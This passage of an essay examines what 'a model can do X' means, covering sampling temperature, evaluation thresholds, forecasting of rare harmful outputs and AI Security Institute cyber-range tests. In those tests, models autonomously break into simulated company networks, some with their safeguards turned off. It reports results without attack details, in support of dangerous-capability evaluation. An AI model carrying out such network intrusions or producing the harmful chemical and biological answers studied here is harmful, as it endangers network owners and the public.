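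Power sampling has done less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on newer Qwen3 models and a Llama model. On MATH-500, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.6. On AIME, where only the Qwen3 models were tested, it did not consistently beat greedy decoding. Qwen3-8B scored 16.7 percent on AIME 2024 with power sampling, 20 percent with greedy decoding and 26.7 percent after reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster version of power sampling that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but none of its four benchmarks was as hard as AIME.

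Power sampling also didn't help Qwen3-4B solve more problems when it had several tries. With eight tries at each of the 500 MATH problems, it solved 400 with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. The method seems to make the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve some of the time.

### Temperature zero on a shared server

Even greedy decoding often gives different outputs on a shared server. In the Thinking Machines test described at the start, the most common text appeared in only 78 of the 1,000 runs.

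The server would produce exactly the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests. But a user can't control other people's requests, which affect how the server rounds its sums, so for a single user the effect is random.

The texts first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which most gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference doesn't affect p. If only "New York City" had been correct, p at temperature zero would have been about 0.8 percent, not zero. It might also have changed with the time of day, because it would have depended on how busy the server was. So when two tokens are almost equally likely, a greedy test on a shared server can give different results on different days.

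Fixing the order of addition makes the software slower. In one of Thinking Machines' tests, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fixed order and 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent after adding the fix to SGLang, a program for running models on servers. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable above temperature zero as well.

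### Who can set the temperature

People who download a model's weights can sample from it at any temperature, as Orly and colleagues did up to 4.2, but users of a company's service can choose only temperatures the company allows. According to Renze and Guven, OpenAI let users set GPT-3.5's temperature between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.7, then widened the range for GPT-4 to between 0 and 2, with a default of 1. OpenAI didn't explain either default.

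Anthropic has gradually stopped letting developers choose the temperature. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, it told developers to set either the temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on April 16, 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, accepts neither setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet.

A request that still includes a temperature can either fail or go through with the setting ignored, depending on how it reaches the model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says that it ignores the setting for Opus 4.7. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the makers of the programming tool Cursor confirmed that their requests failed because they still included a temperature. An evaluator who asks for temperature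 zero through OpenRouter could therefore get ordinary sampled outputs and mistake them for greedy ones.

### Part of the model or a condition

We can treat temperature as part of the system that has the capability or as a condition under which we test it. On the first view, the same weights at temperatures 0.5 and 2 are two systems with different capabilities, just as a thick glass and a thin one differ in fragility. On the second view, there is one model whose success rate varies with temperature, as a single glass is more likely to break in a longer fall.

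Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores. They treat everything that happens to the scores afterwards, including the use of temperature, as a background condition, like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects vases. On this view, better sampling can raise a model's performance without changing what it is able to do. This fits how people describe Karan and Du's result, as revealing an ability the base model already had.

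The comparison with lighting works well for answers of one token, because the scores are the same at every temperature and only the rule for choosing among them changes. The comparison works less well for long answers, because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model processes next. At a high temperature, the model continues from its own stray words. This is more like making Kevin write down random remarks during his inspection and take them seriously afterwards. The temperature is still not part of the weights, but it affects every later step of the reasoning.

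Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary between a model and its conditions is largely a matter of convention, and offer a rule for drawing it. If every evaluation of a model holds some feature fixed, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model. By this rule, temperature is a condition for Qwen3, because evaluators routinely vary it. Outside evaluators can't vary it for Opus 4.7, so for them it is part of the model. Anthropic's staff can presumably change it, which would make it a condition for them.

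The boundary of a model depends on who is testing it because outsiders have access to a service and Anthropic has the weights, so they are testing different things. In either case, the success probability p belongs to the whole set-up, so the rule doesn't change any measurement. It only affects whether we say that a new temperature changes what the model can do or how well the model shows what it can do.

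Harding and Sharadin add that very complex software around a model can amount to a new model. Power sampling might qualify, because it generates and compares many drafts before giving an answer. But like a majority vote, it gets all its information about the problem from the model.

### Some setting, most settings or the deployed setting

Suppose a model's average success rate on a large set of algebra problems is 70 percent at temperature 0, 75 percent at 0.5, 60 percent at 1 and 5 percent at 2. We count it as able to do algebra at a given temperature if its rate there is at least two thirds. The model can then do algebra at some settings but not at most, since it passes at only two of the four. If the company that offers it has fixed the temperature at 1, it cannot do algebra as deployed.

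"Can at some setting" is closest to Harding and Sharadin's account, which requires reliable success under at least one set of conditions. They also recommend comparing models at each model's own best settings. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they compared Codex with GPT-Neo, an open model, and credited GPT-Neo with its best result from three temperatures. As with choosing the best of many prompts, the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high.

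Greedy decoding causes a further difficulty because it either always or never succeeds on a given prompt, apart from variation caused by a shared server. If always succeeding at one setting were enough, the model that solves the ten-choice problem in 0.6 percent of sampled runs would count as perfectly reliable, because greedy decoding happens to solve it and then repeats the same output on every run. Harding and Sharadin avoid this by requiring success across many different queries under the same conditions. A model that gets 70 percent of varied algebra problems right at temperature zero has given much more evidence of ability than one that answers the same problem correctly 1,000 times.

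"Can at most settings" protects against a lucky choice of temperature, but we have to specify the range of temperatures. Every model produces nonsense at a high enough temperature, so if we included all temperatures, no model could do anything at most of them. If we left out temperature 2 in the algebra example, the model would pass at two settings out of three.

Even with a fixed range, the share of temperatures at which a model succeeds depends on how we measure the range. Suppose a model succeeds only below temperature 1. If we consider temperatures from 0.5 to 2, it succeeds in one third of the range. But we could equally describe the settings by the power 1/T, which also runs from 0.5 to 2, and the model then succeeds in two thirds of it. The same difficulty arises in choosing whether to measure falls by height or by speed. Testing a few commonly used temperatures is still a good way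 to find out whether a result is fragile, as long as nobody treats the share of successful settings as a measure of ability.

"Can at the setting as deployed" is the right reading for customers who can't change the temperature. The company in the example shouldn't tell them that its model can do algebra on the grounds that it would pass at a temperature of 0.5. The company could make the claim true by lowering the temperature, without any training. Raising it later could make the claim false, even though the weights stayed the same.

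For a model that anyone can download, "at some setting" is more informative, provided that one setting works across the problems and the evaluator names it. Users of Opus 4.7 have only one setting, so for them all three readings give the same answer. But they have to retest the model periodically, because they can't see whether Anthropic has changed how it samples.

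## A few successes in a test for dangerous capabilities

A success rate that would make an algebra product useless can still be alarming when the task is breaking into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures models' success rates at this task with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help.

### From three runs in ten to every run

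In April 2026 AISI reported results for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The news story *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

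In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

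With so few runs, each result fits a wide range of success probabilities. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for p.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Values of p that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |
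| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100 percent |

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that Mythos Preview improved. If the nine successes had fallen among the 20 runs at random, a gap at least this large would appear 37 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview may also have had the same p, such as 20 percent. The average number of completed steps is better evidence of a difference between those two models, because failed runs also contribute to it.

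### When "the model can do this" became true

By April, a model could carry out the attack in The Last Ones, if one success is enough to show that. If "can" means succeeding more often than not, the later version of Mythos Preview may have been the first model that could, but six successes in ten runs don't establish that its success rate is above half.

After three successes in ten attempts, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

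That conclusion seems right, because a model is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the attack 30 percent of the time would get each step right about 96 percent of the time. An attacker can also try again, and five independent attempts at 30 percent give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. But this assumes that a failed attempt uses up only computing time, as it did in The Last Ones, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a guarded network, the owner might shut the attacker out after the first failure, so the chance of success on a single attempt would matter most.

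AISI is more cautious about what failures show. The first Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

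This caution is justified when a model runs out of tokens, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million. Taken too far, though, it would stop anyone from concluding that a model can't do something. Evaluators can avoid this problem by including the budget in the claim and saying that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into Zero Energy with the time and tokens it had.

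For the two Astra models, the threshold hardly matters, since they probably pass any threshold up to about 70 percent. It is less clear which networks the claim covers. All 23 successes were on one network, with no security staff watching and no real users. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. A dozen successes on Zero Energy are strong evidence about that kind of network, but they don't show how many other kinds the models could break into. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a broader test, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges, or 38 percent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

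### Lower thresholds for greater harm

A simple calculation supports Harding and Sharadin's remark that a single case of harmful behaviour may be cause for concern. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent all the harm, each success would do damage H, and people will make n attempts. The expected damage is n × p × H, so the precaution is worth its cost when

p > C / (n × H).

If the precaution costs $1 million, each success does $100 million of damage and there will be ten attempts, the threshold is 0.1 percent. If each success does ten times as much damage, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent.

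The philosopher Richard Rudner made a related argument about evidence in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and Rudner argued that this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

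Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same risk at earlier stages of research. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Recording a tumour on a borderline slide could lead to needless regulation, while treating the slide as harmless could endanger people's health. Researchers have to make that choice before they can report a tumour rate.

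Harding and Sharadin's remark lowers the success rate that "can" requires, while Rudner's argument lowers the evidence needed to act as if the model had reached that rate. Suppose that every value of the model's success rate p is equally likely before the test. Three successes in ten attempts then leave an 11 percent chance that p is above one half. A regulator could insist that "can" means succeeding more than half the time and still restrict the model because an 11 percent chance is too high. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to act on weaker evidence, but they don't require a change in the meaning of "can".

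### One success in 100,000

If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a million attempts will produce ten successes on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. But a user who tries once will almost certainly fail, and an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance of seeing no successes. If the model's output is a set of instructions that people can copy, one success may do most of the damage.

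By the 3/n rule, showing that p is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failures in a row. If each attempt at a cyber range cost $168, 300,000 attempts would cost about $50 million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare outputs from a small sample of prompts. For each prompt, they estimate p, the probability of a "success", which here means an unwanted output. The highest p among the prompts tends to rise as the number of prompts, n, grows. They assume that, for large n, the logarithm of this highest p shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

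Suppose that the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous prompt in 100,000 would then produce the unwanted output about 1.7 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values of p in their sample.

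They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests they computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of that size might not change a decision. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all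 the prompts. This comparison matters more for safety, because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained useful information. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed one half. They also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the unwanted output when each prompt is tried once. That chance can be high even when p is low for every prompt, as in the example with a million attempts.

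The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as those the model will later receive. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, so a forecast could be too low even if the trend holds. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but it tested those forecasts on a set only about 2.3 times as large as the one used to make them. Neither method would help much with a dozen runs on one cyber range, because both need estimates of p for many different prompts.

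### How safety frameworks count attempts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, defines levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI says a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal.

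The definition doesn't specify a success rate or a number of attempts. "Many" refers to the systems, not to how often the model succeeds on each. On a literal reading, one success in 12 runs on a hardened target might meet the second criterion as well as 12 in 12. Thesis9 reports that AISI sees its results as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models, particularly for the second criterion. Because the models succeeded in every completed run, nobody had to decide how many successes would have been enough.

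OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level when it first assessed Astra. This lowers the standard of evidence, as Rudner would recommend, but not the success rate that the level requires. Anthropic applied the same standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make, for example, biological weapons.

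Whether a developer can rule out a capability depends on how many attempts it makes and what success rate p it wants to exclude. Twelve failures in 12 runs are compatible with a p as high as 26 percent, so they rule out a threshold of 50 percent but not one of 10 percent. Outsiders could check the decision if a framework specified a success rate and a budget, such as one success in 100 attempts at a stated cost per attempt.

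### Whether the stakes belong in "can"

One objection to a threshold that falls as the harm grows is that it confuses what a model can do with what we should do about it. Suppose a security firm is considering a model for testing its clients' defences, and the model breaks in three times out of ten. The firm may say that the model can't do the job, while a regulator looking at the same ten runs says that it can. If companies then made better backups, so that break-ins did less damage, the regulator's threshold would rise. The model might no longer count as able to break into networks, even though its chance of getting in hadn't changed.

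If context sets the standard for "can", as Jaster thinks, the firm and the regulator are both right, but their readers still have to guess which standard each is using.

A better solution is to report the rate and leave the cut-off to whoever makes the decision. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a similar reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them, because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes.

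Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Douglas's point about the slides also applies, because AISI had to choose a token limit and decide how to treat GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run. Counting that run as a failure would have made the result 11 of 12.

These choices affect the rate, but evaluators can publish them along with the number of runs, as AISI did with the interrupted run. Three successes in ten can then give a hospital with old, poorly defended computers a reason to improve its security, and the security firm a reason to keep its human testers.
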